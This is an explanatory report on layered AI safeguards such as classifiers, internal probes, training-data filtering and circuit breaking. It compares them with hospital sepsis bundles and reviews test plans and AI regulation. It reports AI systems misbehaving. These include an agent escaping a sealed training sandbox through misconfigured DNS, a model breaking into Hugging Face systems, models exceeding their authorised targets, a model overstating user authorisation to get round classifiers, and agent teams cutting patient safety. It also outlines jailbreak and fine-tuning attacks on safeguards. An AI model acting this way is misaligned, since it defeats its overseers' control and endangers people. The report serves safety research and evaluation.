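The early version that people attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, trained to block information on chemical weapons, increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% with safety training alone to under 5%.

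### Probes inside the model

Attackers later got past this pair of classifiers by scattering a request among harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the request. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the answer together with the request.

The single classifier seemed to do better than the earlier pair. Attackers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the pair. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable would still occur about a quarter of the time, so the improvement is uncertain. The result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that more layers are always better, because one classifier given the whole conversation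 may match two that are each given half.

The researchers then added a different source of information, a linear probe, which is a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the conversation is harmful. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, because the model already produces that activity when it writes its answer.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The probe did almost as well as the better classifier. When they averaged the probe's score with that classifier's, fewer attacks got through than with either alone or with the two classifiers combined, which cost more to run. The probe's scores were less correlated with that classifier's than the two classifiers' scores were with each other, even though all three were trained on similar data.

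This is unusually good evidence that a package can beat its best component. Every system in the comparison refused the same share of ordinary conversations, 0.1%, so a stricter setting cannot explain the gain. The researchers chose the weights for each average using the test data, which can exaggerate the benefit, but equal weights did about as well. Another limitation is that the attacks were fixed in advance. The result also does not show whether the components' misses are independent, because the combination averages two scores instead of letting either component block an exchange.

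In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the external classifier. The system then decides from a weighted average of the two scores. The table compares this system with the earlier versions. It uses Cunningham and colleagues' definition of a serious vulnerability, which is an attack that gets at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers on more than five of eight dangerous questions.

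| System | Computing cost relative to the original pair | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts (number found) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 1.9 (13) | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.9 (2) | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 0.9 (5) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.5 (1) | 0.050% |

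The cost saving is much better established than the security gain. The last system had only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000, which includes the estimates for all the other systems. The systems also differed in the models they used and protected, and the researchers changed some of the questions and rewards partway through.

The arrangement that uses less compute also gives up some defence in depth. The external classifier never sees an exchange that the probe does not flag, so an attacker only has to evade the probe. The researchers reduce this risk by making the probe so sensitive that it flags over 100 times as many exchanges as the system refuses.

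### Filtering before training and safeguards afterwards

The classifiers and the probe are useful only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove them, so its safeguards have to be in the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing text related to biological threats from the training data for some of them.

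They also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after the main training. It trains a model so that harmful material scrambles its internal processing. In this version, the researchers also disturbed the model's internal activity to provoke bad answers, then trained the model not to give them.

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page published with the models, gives scores for each safeguard alone and for both together. The biology questions each have four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%.

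| Safeguards | Average on biology threat questions | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.66% | 56.05% |
| Data filtering | 29.90% | 55.53% |
| Circuit breaking | 25.93% | 56.43% |
| Both | 25.87% | 56.60% |

In this test, adding the filter to circuit breaking made no meaningful difference. Circuit breaking had already brought the score down almost to the level of guessing, so the filter had little left to remove. The combination had an advantage only when the researchers attacked the models.

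| Attack | Data filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on biology texts | Resists for up to 10,000 training steps | Fails much sooner | About as good as filtering |
| Putting the relevant information in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Both attacks together | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Combining filtering with circuit breaking is worthwhile even if the combination doesn't beat the better safeguard against each attack, because filtering works best against one attack and circuit breaking against another. The combination did better than either safeguard alone against two further attacks, which used worked examples in the prompt or direct changes to the model's internal activity.

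But no model withstood further training combined with information in the prompt. The training presumably disables circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplies the knowledge that filtering kept out. This attack is less worrying when the attacker already has that information, since they could just read it. Even so, it shows that defending against two attacks separately does not guarantee protection against both together.

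The combination had fairly small drawbacks. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the average score on general tests hardly changed, although the score on one broad test of knowledge fell from 44.9% to 42.1%. However, the models were small, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues also combined the filter with training on documents containing false information about biological threats, expecting this to make the dangerous knowledge harder to restore. The added training helped little and often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions, perhaps because even false information about biology made the models better at guessing.

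### Kinds of alignment training

Developers can also combine several kinds of training aimed at a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first compared training sets separately. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

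| Added training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour across three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

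The advice used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples and worked as well. It also gave the best overall result in a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

In other experiments, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) together with stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Some of this gain may come from the extra text, since larger training sets generally did better. A fairer comparison would use the same total amount of text for documents alone, stories alone and a mixture.

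Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefits survive reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. They started with four versions of a smaller model. One had only ordinary training on conversations. The other three had also learned from the constitution documents, and two of those also had better conversation data. The improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, and they conclude that the methods "stack on top of each other".

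They probably do, at least to some extent, since the versions with the added training stayed ahead. But none of the four versions was trained on the better conversation data without the documents, so the experiment can't show whether the documents add anything to that data, or whether the combination beats its best component. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating.

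### What the gains have in common

The strongest evidence favours combining components that use different information. Fixed rules and a judge check the same action, but the rules look for exact patterns while the judge interprets the meaning. A probe uses activity inside the model that an external classifier does not receive. In both cases, combining different methods worked better than combining similar ones. Using different suppliers, as with the DeepSeek judge, did not have the same effect.

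Acting at a different stage helps if it lets a component do something the others cannot. Data filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, so an attacker has to add it, while circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in place and disrupts its use. Separate classifiers for requests and answers also act at different stages, but the separation was partly a weakness because neither classifier had access to the whole conversation.

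A gain is easiest to predict when a component covers a threat that nothing else in the package addresses. For example, a login requirement protects a list of tools whether or not the refusal filter works. The benefit resembles independent action in cancer treatment, where each patient benefits from whichever drug suits their tumour. Unlike a tumour, though, an attacker can exploit whichever threat has the weakest defence, and a package with one component for each threat has no second layer if that defence fails.

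## How developers can design and test a package

Hospitals have some written guidance on developing care bundles, and an AI developer could adapt much of it. IHI described what a finished bundle should look like but not how to develop one. In *Identifying the Bundle/Care Development Process in Clinical Risk Management*, Sebastiani, Scacchetti and colleagues (2024) searched for studies that explained the process and found only 16 among the 1,372 they retrieved.

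The most detailed of these methods comes from a Dutch team led by Borgert. Designers define the problem, search for evidence, pick feasible practices, score them to choose at most five, and check the draft against IHI's rules. They then pilot the bundle on a small group of patients and monitor how well staff carry out each component.

A careful search for evidence doesn't guarantee a good bundle. The surgical bundle in Anthony's trial also began with a literature review, yet it did worse than usual care. Borgert's steps include neither a check for whether two practices prevent the same infections nor a rule for dropping a practice later. An AI developer needs both, and can test for overlap far more cheaply than a hospital can.

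### Choosing the components

The developer should begin by writing down the specific harm and the routes to it, because "misuse" is too vague to test. Suppose a company wants to stop people from using its coding assistant, which can run commands, to break into computers. It could define the harm as a user obtaining a working attack on a machine they have no permission to test. A user might ask for this openly, disguise the request over a long conversation, or give the assistant an innocent-sounding job that involves running the attack. The package needs at least one component to address each route.

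| Route to the harm | Component | What the component reads |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | Request classifier | The user's latest request |
| Disguised request | Conversation classifier | The whole exchange |
| Disguised request | Probe | The model's internal activity |
| Harmful commands | Fixed rules | The text of each command |

With a table like this, the company can spot a route it has left uncovered or a component that serves no purpose. Disguised requests are probably the hardest to detect, so the package covers them with two components that use different information. In Yang's tests, using different information mattered more than buying a second judge from another supplier.

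*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a similar problem in world models, which predict what will happen if a robot or other system takes a given action. Some designs use one model both to predict outcomes and to score them. The prediction and the check on it can fail together because they share training data and internal representations.

The company should also set limits on false refusals, delay and computing cost before testing, because people who have seen the results may choose limits that the package already meets. The right limits depend on the harm the package is meant to prevent. Anthropic knew that Fable 5's biology safeguards would block many legitimate questions, and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A company that only wanted to stop its chatbot from revealing discount codes could not justify blocking as many.

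### Responsibility for the whole package

Every component needs an owner who will notice when it stops working. Someone must also be responsible for the whole package, because the components can fail together even if every owner does their job well. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of AI agents.

The researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

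Teams usually sacrificed more safety than a single agent did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found a harmful result, they tried to fix it less often. Many treated such results as outside their assigned task. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility.

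They then tried several changes, usually running each arrangement about 30 times on each model. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how much of each gain came from agents testing the whole program, discovering harm and trying to fix it.

| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in points | Share of the gain explained |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
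| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Designated safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Specification and lead | 31.8 | 62% |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The safety lead was one of the programmers and had authority to change any file. Mutual critique did not reliably help, even when reviewers were prompted to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

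The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead. Agents that had the specification did not test the program more often, but they apparently made more cautious choices in their own parts of it. Together, the two changes gained less than the sum of their separate gains, which was 41.6 points. The combination beat the lead alone by about five points and was more consistent. Only the combination reliably brought teams up to the level of a single agent.

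The gain in safety involved a trade-off, because a program that catches more sepsis cases also tends to treat more people and cost more. The changes may have made the teams more cautious without making them better at recognising sepsis. The combination was also the most reliable change in a second task, building a news recommender, but one model remained 8 points behind a single agent in that task. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap there.

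The experiment gives a company some reason to appoint one person with authority over every component and to write down what the package must achieve, but little reason to rely on component owners to review one another's work. All five models were Claude models, and human teams may behave differently.

### The test plan

Before the first test, the company should decide what results would lead it to remove a component. Otherwise, whoever built the component can always find a reason to keep it. For the coding assistant, the company might drop a component if, without it, fewer than 5 more of the 1,000 recorded attacks and fewer than 10 more of the 500 new ones get through.

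The company should then run the same inputs through:

- the whole package, in the order and with the settings that users will get
- each component alone
- the package with each component removed in turn
- the model with no safeguards

This takes ten arrangements for four components and 16 for seven. Testing each component alone identifies the best one, which the package has to beat. Removing a component measures what it adds to the rest. The run with no safeguards shows how many attacks would have failed anyway. The order matters because some faults appear only when the components are combined, as when Bhowmik's wrapping cut the reranker off from the memory store.

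With four components, the company could test all 16 combinations. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, so the company might first use a fractional factorial design, which tests only a selected subset, to find the strong components, and then test every combination of those.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the company should run every arrangement several times, including the one with no safeguards. If the results of two arrangements differ no more than repeated runs of one arrangement do, the difference may be noise.

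Recorded attacks cannot adapt when the package changes, so the company also needs testers, human or automated, who know how the package works and can keep changing their approach. They should put the same effort into attacking each version of the package. If they spend a month on the full package and an afternoon on each reduced version, the reduced versions will look safer than they are.

The company should measure false refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic. It can also test harmless prompts written to look suspicious, but it should report those results separately because safeguards refuse such prompts far more often. The company should not tell the people or models grading the answers which arrangement of safeguards produced them.

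### A worked example with four components

Suppose the company tests its coding assistant and gets the invented results below. The company allows at most 100 refusals per 10,000 harmless requests. To save effort, the adaptive testers did not attack the components individually.

| Safeguards in use | Recorded attacks that succeeded, of 1,000 | Adaptive attacks that succeeded, of 500 | Harmless requests refused, of 10,000 |
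|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 430 | 20 |
| Request classifier only | 130 | – | 80 |
| Conversation classifier only | 90 | – | 55 |
| Probe only | 200 | – | 40 |
| Fixed rules only | 480 | – | 30 |
| All four | 20 | 30 | 120 |
| All except the request classifier | 20 | 31 | 75 |
| All except the conversation classifier | 65 | 90 | 105 |
| All except the probe | 32 | 55 | 110 |
| All except the fixed rules | 60 | 36 | 113 |

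Used alone, the request classifier cuts successful attacks from 800 to 130. But removing it from the full package lets no additional recorded attacks through, because the other components stop every attack it stops. It also refuses 45 harmless requests that no other component would refuse. The full package exceeds its limit for false refusals, and the request classifier is the only component whose removal alone would bring the package within that limit.

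The fixed rules look weak alone because they miss 480 attacks, but the package lets through three times as many recorded attacks without them. They add much less against the adaptive testers, perhaps because those testers learned to write commands that match none of the rules. The fixed rules stay in the package under the company's removal rule, and they cause only seven extra refusals.

The company should therefore stop the request classifier from blocking requests. The remaining three components together let through 20 recorded attacks, while the conversation classifier alone lets through 90. They also refuse 75 harmless requests, compared with its 55, so the company should make the conversation classifier stricter until it also refuses 75. If that stricter version still lets through 70 attacks, the package clearly beats its best component.

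Repeated runs help show which differences are real. Suppose that in two more runs, removing the probe let 9 and 14 more recorded attacks succeed, while removing the request classifier changed the number by +2 and −1. The probe's contribution looks real, while the small changes from removing the request classifier look like noise.

The adaptive result for the request classifier is less certain. The difference was one extra success in 500 attempts, with a margin of error of about 15 either way, which is wider than the removal rule's limit of 10. With 2,000 attempts on each arrangement, the margin would shrink to about 7 per 500. The company should run that larger test before permanently removing the classifier.

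If the company had multiplied the four components' separate miss rates, it would have expected about two recorded attacks to get past the package, but 20 do.

### What these tests cannot settle

This kind of test can't measure the risk of rare catastrophes. If none of 10,000 attacks succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million failed attacks, all resembling the ones it is worried about. Testers also can't carry out a real catastrophe, so they have to measure something milder and assume that the results apply to catastrophes.

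Organisational controls are hard to switch on and off. A company cannot replay last year's release decisions without its review board, and it makes too few of them to compare. It can run drills, such as planting a false alert and timing the response, but staff may behave differently once they suspect a drill. Srinivasan and colleagues could test a safety lead properly because a team of AI agents can do the same job 30 times without remembering the previous attempts.

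The plan can also undervalue a component that matters only when another fails. Two components that stop the same attacks will both look useless, so the company should remove one at a time and repeat the tests after each removal.

Suppose the company also tests the coding assistant with both classifiers off, and 140 recorded attacks succeed. With only the conversation classifier off, 65 succeed. The request classifier therefore stops 75 attacks per 1,000 when the conversation classifier fails, even though it adds nothing when the conversation classifier works. The company can find such backups by switching off components in pairs, but this covers only the failures that someone has thought of.

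### Whether to keep an idle backup

Safeguards sometimes fail in ways that nobody tested, and an incident at OpenAI in September 2026 is a good argument for backups. An AI agent was working on a training task in an environment that should have had no internet access, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The agent used a misconfigured DNS service, which matches website names to their addresses, to send a question to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and staff began to investigate three minutes later. They stopped the job after two and a half hours.

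A monitor that looks for internet access has nothing to detect while the seal holds, so a test of the package on an ordinary day would have shown that this monitor added nothing. But the incident also shows that a backup can be of limited use, since the agent's message had already gone out. OpenAI later added blocks in two independent layers.

The case against keeping a backup is that it has drawbacks every day but helps only occasionally. Suppose the conversation classifier in the worked example is down 1% of the time, at random. Keeping the request classifier active would then prevent an average of 0.75 successful attacks per 1,000, but it would cause 45 extra refusals per 10,000 harmless requests. More components also mean more code that can fail, and staff may rely on a backup that stopped working months ago.

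However, if attackers can tell when the conversation classifier is down, or can overload it themselves, most attacks may come during that 1% of the time. The company should then compare 140 successful attacks per 1,000 with 65, which makes the request classifier look much more valuable.

A compromise is to keep the request classifier running but let it block only when the conversation classifier stops responding. Ordinary users would then see almost none of the request classifier's false refusals. The company would still have to pay for the computing, and it should regularly disable the conversation classifier in a test environment to check that the backup takes over. This arrangement does not help when the conversation classifier appears to work but has started to miss a new kind of attack.

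Developers can also stop the model whenever an essential safeguard is unavailable. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that does this and can halt research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room goes down, model output stops. This removes some of the need for a backup, but every fault causes an outage. A company could accept outages more easily in research than in a product that hospitals or emergency services depend on.

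An idle backup seems worth keeping if the harm is severe, the main safeguard can visibly fail, and the backup causes few false refusals while on standby. If the harm is mild, the developer would do better to spend the money making the main safeguard more reliable.

### What developers report about their packages

Developers publish much about their safeguards, but describing the layers is not evidence that the whole package or any of its parts works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes defence in depth from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞, this approach has four layers: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The table gives the main layers at each stage.

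| Stage | Main protections |
|---|---|
| Research | Containment and monitoring |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Alignment training, classifiers and later investigation |

This follows some of the design advice above, because the protections change with the routes to harm. During training, for instance, OpenAI emphasises containment and does not yet rely on the model's alignment. The stopping time and the September incident are evidence about particular parts of the package, mainly monitoring and the ability to intervene. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as an aspiration.

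Much of the published evidence concerns single components. After a model broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gave models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. If Astra also ran without those safeguards, the result is evidence that better training helps, but it doesn't show how much the other controls add.

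In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Flags are an imperfect measure because a model that hides its misbehaviour better would also receive fewer of them.

Some of OpenAI's evidence comes from a test closer to the plan above. OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. This is useful evidence about monitoring, but future incidents may not resemble these few.

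Anthropic came close to testing a bundle with a component removed when it compared Mythos 5 with Fable 5, the more heavily guarded version of the same model. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing software exploits. Fable 5, whose classifiers pass such tasks to Opus 4.8, scored about the same as Opus 4.8. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognise such tasks in a standard test, but disguised requests from attackers are harder to recognise.

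Evidence about whole packages comes mainly from people trying to break them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that in more than 1,000 hours of testing Fable 5's safeguards, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many kinds of harmful request. This is evidence that the package resists universal jailbreaks, but not that it resists narrower attacks, such as the bypass Amazon researchers found. It also doesn't show whether the best classifier alone would have done as well.

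Figures on the burden of safeguards have similar limits. For example, Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5 falls back to the older model combines correct blocks with mistaken ones. OpenAI reported that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Reporting both results is good practice because a model can easily improve on one by getting worse on the other.

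The system card for Mythos 5.1 contains some evidence about how layers affect each other. During internal use, Anthropic caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Monitoring thus caught failures that had got past other controls. But the count excludes failures the monitor missed, so it doesn't show how often failures get past the whole package.

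None of these results compares a complete package with its best component. Developers have one good reason not to publish such a test in full: a table of results with each component removed would show attackers which safeguard to concentrate on. They could still publish the residual rate and false refusals for the whole package, and the result for the best component under a neutral label such as "component A". Outside testers could check the full table in confidence.

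## How regulators can require and judge packages

New York has required hospitals to treat sepsis with a bundle since 2013, and since 2015 the US government has required hospitals nationwide to report whether they deliver a similar one. Both rules were based on guidelines that relied heavily on one promising trial, whose results three larger trials failed to confirm.

### Early goal-directed therapy

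In 2001 Emanuel Rivers and colleagues published a trial of 263 patients with severe sepsis or septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) at one US hospital. Half received usual care, and the other half received early goal-directed therapy, a fixed plan for the first six hours. Staff inserted a central line to measure the pressure in the veins near the heart and the oxygen in the blood returning to it. They gave fluids until the venous pressure reached a target, and drugs if blood pressure was still too low. If the oxygen level stayed low, they added blood transfusions and dobutamine, which makes the heart beat harder.

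In hospital, 30.5% of patients on the plan died, against 46.5% of those on usual care. *Management of septic shock* notes that professional societies recommended the plan in guidelines from 2004, mainly because of this trial, although nobody knew which parts of the plan had saved lives.

The results of three larger trials, with 4,183 patients in total, came out in 2014 and 2015. The table gives deaths within 60 days for the first two trials and within 90 days for the others.

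| Trial | Hospitals | Patients | Deaths with the therapy | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 1 in the US | 263 | 44.3% | 56.9% |
| ProCESS | 31 in the US | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.9% |
| ARISE | 51, mainly in Australia and New Zealand | 1,591 | 18.6% | 18.8% |
| ProMISe | 56 in England | 1,251 | 29.5% | 29.2% |

ProCESS also had a third group, whose simpler plan did not require a central line, transfusions or dobutamine. In that group, 18.2% of patients died, so dropping the most invasive components did no visible harm. A later analysis pooled the individual records of 3,723 patients from the three trials and again found no reduction in deaths, according to *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock*.

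These results do not mean that early treatment is useless. *Early goal-directed resuscitation of patients with septic shock* shows that Rivers's patients were sicker, with an average blood lactate of 7.7 in the treated group against 4.8 in ProCESS. (High lactate can be a sign that the body's tissues lack oxygen.) Patients in the later trials had also often received fluids before being assigned to a group, which *Early goal-directed therapy* raises as a concern about comparing the trials. By then, usual care included much of what had been new in 2001. The later trials therefore tested whether the targets and the central line improve on good basic care, and found no benefit.

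### New York's sepsis rules

In April 2012 a 12-year-old New Yorker, Rory Staunton, died of sepsis after doctors had missed the signs. His parents campaigned for better care, and in 2013 the state ordered every hospital to adopt a sepsis protocol. Hospitals could write their own, but according to *Recent advances in understanding and managing sepsis*, every protocol had to require three steps within three hours: a lactate test, blood cultures (tests for microbes in the blood) taken before antibiotics, and broad-spectrum antibiotics. A six-hour bundle added fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure for patients who needed them.

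Christopher Seymour and colleagues (2017) studied about 49,000 of these patients in 149 hospitals. Each extra hour staff took to complete the three-hour bundle was associated with 4% higher odds of death, the same increase as for each hour's delay in giving antibiotics. Delaying the whole bundle therefore seemed no worse than delaying the antibiotics alone. For fluids, the increase was 1%, with an interval from 1% lower to 2% higher. Doctors may have given fluids fastest to the patients nearest death, which would hide a benefit. Still, antibiotics have the best support of the treatments in the bundle.

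In a study of children treated under the same rules, completing the full bundle of cultures, antibiotics and fluids within an hour was associated with 41% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.59, interval 0.38 to 0.93), while antibiotics within an hour had an odds ratio of 0.78 (0.55 to 1.12). *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality* cites these figures as a reason not to concentrate on antibiotics alone. But the two intervals overlap over most of their range, and the fact that only the bundle's result is statistically significant does not show that the bundle beats its best component.

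Jeremy Kahn and colleagues (2019) tested whether the rules themselves saved lives by comparing New York with four states that had no such rules, using about a million hospital admissions. The share of sepsis patients who died within 30 days fell from 26.3% to 22.0% in New York and from 22.0% to 19.1% in the other states. The decline in the other states was about two-thirds as large as New York's. After adjusting for differences in patients and earlier trends, the researchers estimated that by the tenth quarter, New York's death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than it would have been without the rules (interval 1.0 to 5.4).

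This is better evidence than most hospital bundles have, because the other states show the background trend. However, New York started with a higher death rate, so it had more room to improve. Its hospitals also began to use more central lines relative to the other states, and these lines expose patients to the infections that the central-line bundle is supposed to prevent.

Better compliance probably accounts for only part of the fall in deaths. *Decoding Sepsis* reports that the share of New York patients who received the three-hour bundle on time rose from 53.4% to 64.7% over 27 months, while the risk-adjusted death rate fell from 28.8% to 24.4%. To explain the whole fall, the bundle would have had to save 39 of every 100 additional patients who received it on time, but fewer than 30 in 100 patients were dying. Hospitals may also have recognised sepsis sooner or started recording milder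 cases.

### The federal SEP-1 measure

In October 2015 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main US public health insurance programmes, began requiring hospitals to report their compliance with a sepsis bundle called SEP-1. Like IHI's bundles, SEP-1 is scored all-or-none.

Rhee, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Implementation of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, examined 114 hospitals before and after the change. Their full paper, *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management*, covers 117,510 patients. Lactate testing rose immediately. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics was already increasing and continued at the same pace, and the share of patients who died or went to a hospice did not fall. The measure increased lactate testing, which was the easiest component to change and perhaps the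 least likely to save a life without the others.

Supporters of SEP-1 point to studies in which patients who received the full bundle survived more often. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* suggests one reason to distrust those studies. Among 590 patients, staff were less likely to complete the bundle for those with other serious illnesses, confusion or no fever. Such patients are harder to diagnose and more likely to die anyway. Once the researchers adjusted for these differences, the link between compliance and survival disappeared.

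New York's rules may have worked better than SEP-1 because the state let hospitals design their own protocols and published their results. That would fit Resar and colleagues' view that bundles succeed by making teams reorganise their work. However, SEP-1 took effect in every state at once, so researchers had no states without it for comparison, and many hospitals had already adopted similar bundles.

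### The bundle, its best part or the outcome

A health department could require the bundle, require only prompt antibiotics, or judge hospitals by how many patients die.

Requiring the whole sepsis bundle gives staff clear instructions and is fairly easy to audit. But a hospital that gives antibiotics in ten minutes and forgets to repeat a lactate test fails the requirement, just like a hospital that does nothing. Requiring only antibiotics removes that problem and follows the strongest evidence, but it would also encourage doctors to give antibiotics to people who turn out not to have sepsis. Blood cultures help doctors narrow or stop treatment later, so they can be worth requiring even if they don't reduce deaths.

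If regulators judge hospitals by death rates, hospitals are free to drop a useless component. But death rates depend on how sick the patients are, and a hospital can improve its rate by diagnosing sepsis in milder cases. Small hospitals also have too few deaths for a reliable comparison.

Judging packages by their outcomes is even harder for AI. A regulator cannot wait to count biological attacks, and a year without one is weak evidence that the safeguards work. The regulator has to use a substitute, such as the share of test attacks that get past a package. This measure is closer to an outcome than a list of components is, but its value depends on how closely the tests resemble real attacks.

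### What AI rules ask for in December 2026

The EU has the most detailed requirements. Article 55 of its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

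A company that signs must send a report to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. The report must compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the "fully elicited" model, meaning one whose abilities testers have done their best to bring out. This compares the package with having no controls, which is the easiest of the three yardsticks to meet.

The company must also describe every safety control and its limitations. The more its decision to release the model depends on a control, the more thoroughly it must test that control, including against people trying to defeat it. So the code calls for evidence about both single controls and the package. It does not require the company to compare the package with its best component or to test the package with one component removed. The closest it comes is to list rerunning tests with safeguards of varying strength as one way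 to show that test results are sound.

The duties behind the code became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

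California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to describe how they manage risk. Large developers must publish a framework that says how they "approach" matters including applying controls, reviewing whether those controls are adequate, and using third parties to assess how well they work (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

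New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its list is very similar, but developers must describe "in detail" how they "handle" each item, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements*. Registration opened on 10 November 2026 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a training-computation threshold. They must report serious incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*).

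| Rules | Evidence on single controls | Evidence on the whole package | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Description of each; tests where the release decision depends on them | Comparison with the unguarded model | Voluntary; the duties behind it enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | Description of approach | Summary of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Detailed description | Summary of risk assessments | In force from January 2027 |

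Illinois' SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it starts to apply in 2027. An earlier draft of SB 53 also required yearly audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An audit of that kind, like SEP-1, measures compliance. It can establish that a company did what it promised, but a company could keep every promise and still have safeguards that all miss the same attack.

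### Safety cases and hidden assumptions of independence

In a safety case, a company states a main claim, such as "this model is safe enough to release", breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Nuclear and offshore oil operators in Britain have long had to write safety cases. The EU code does not use the term, but it similarly requires a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable and a description of the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

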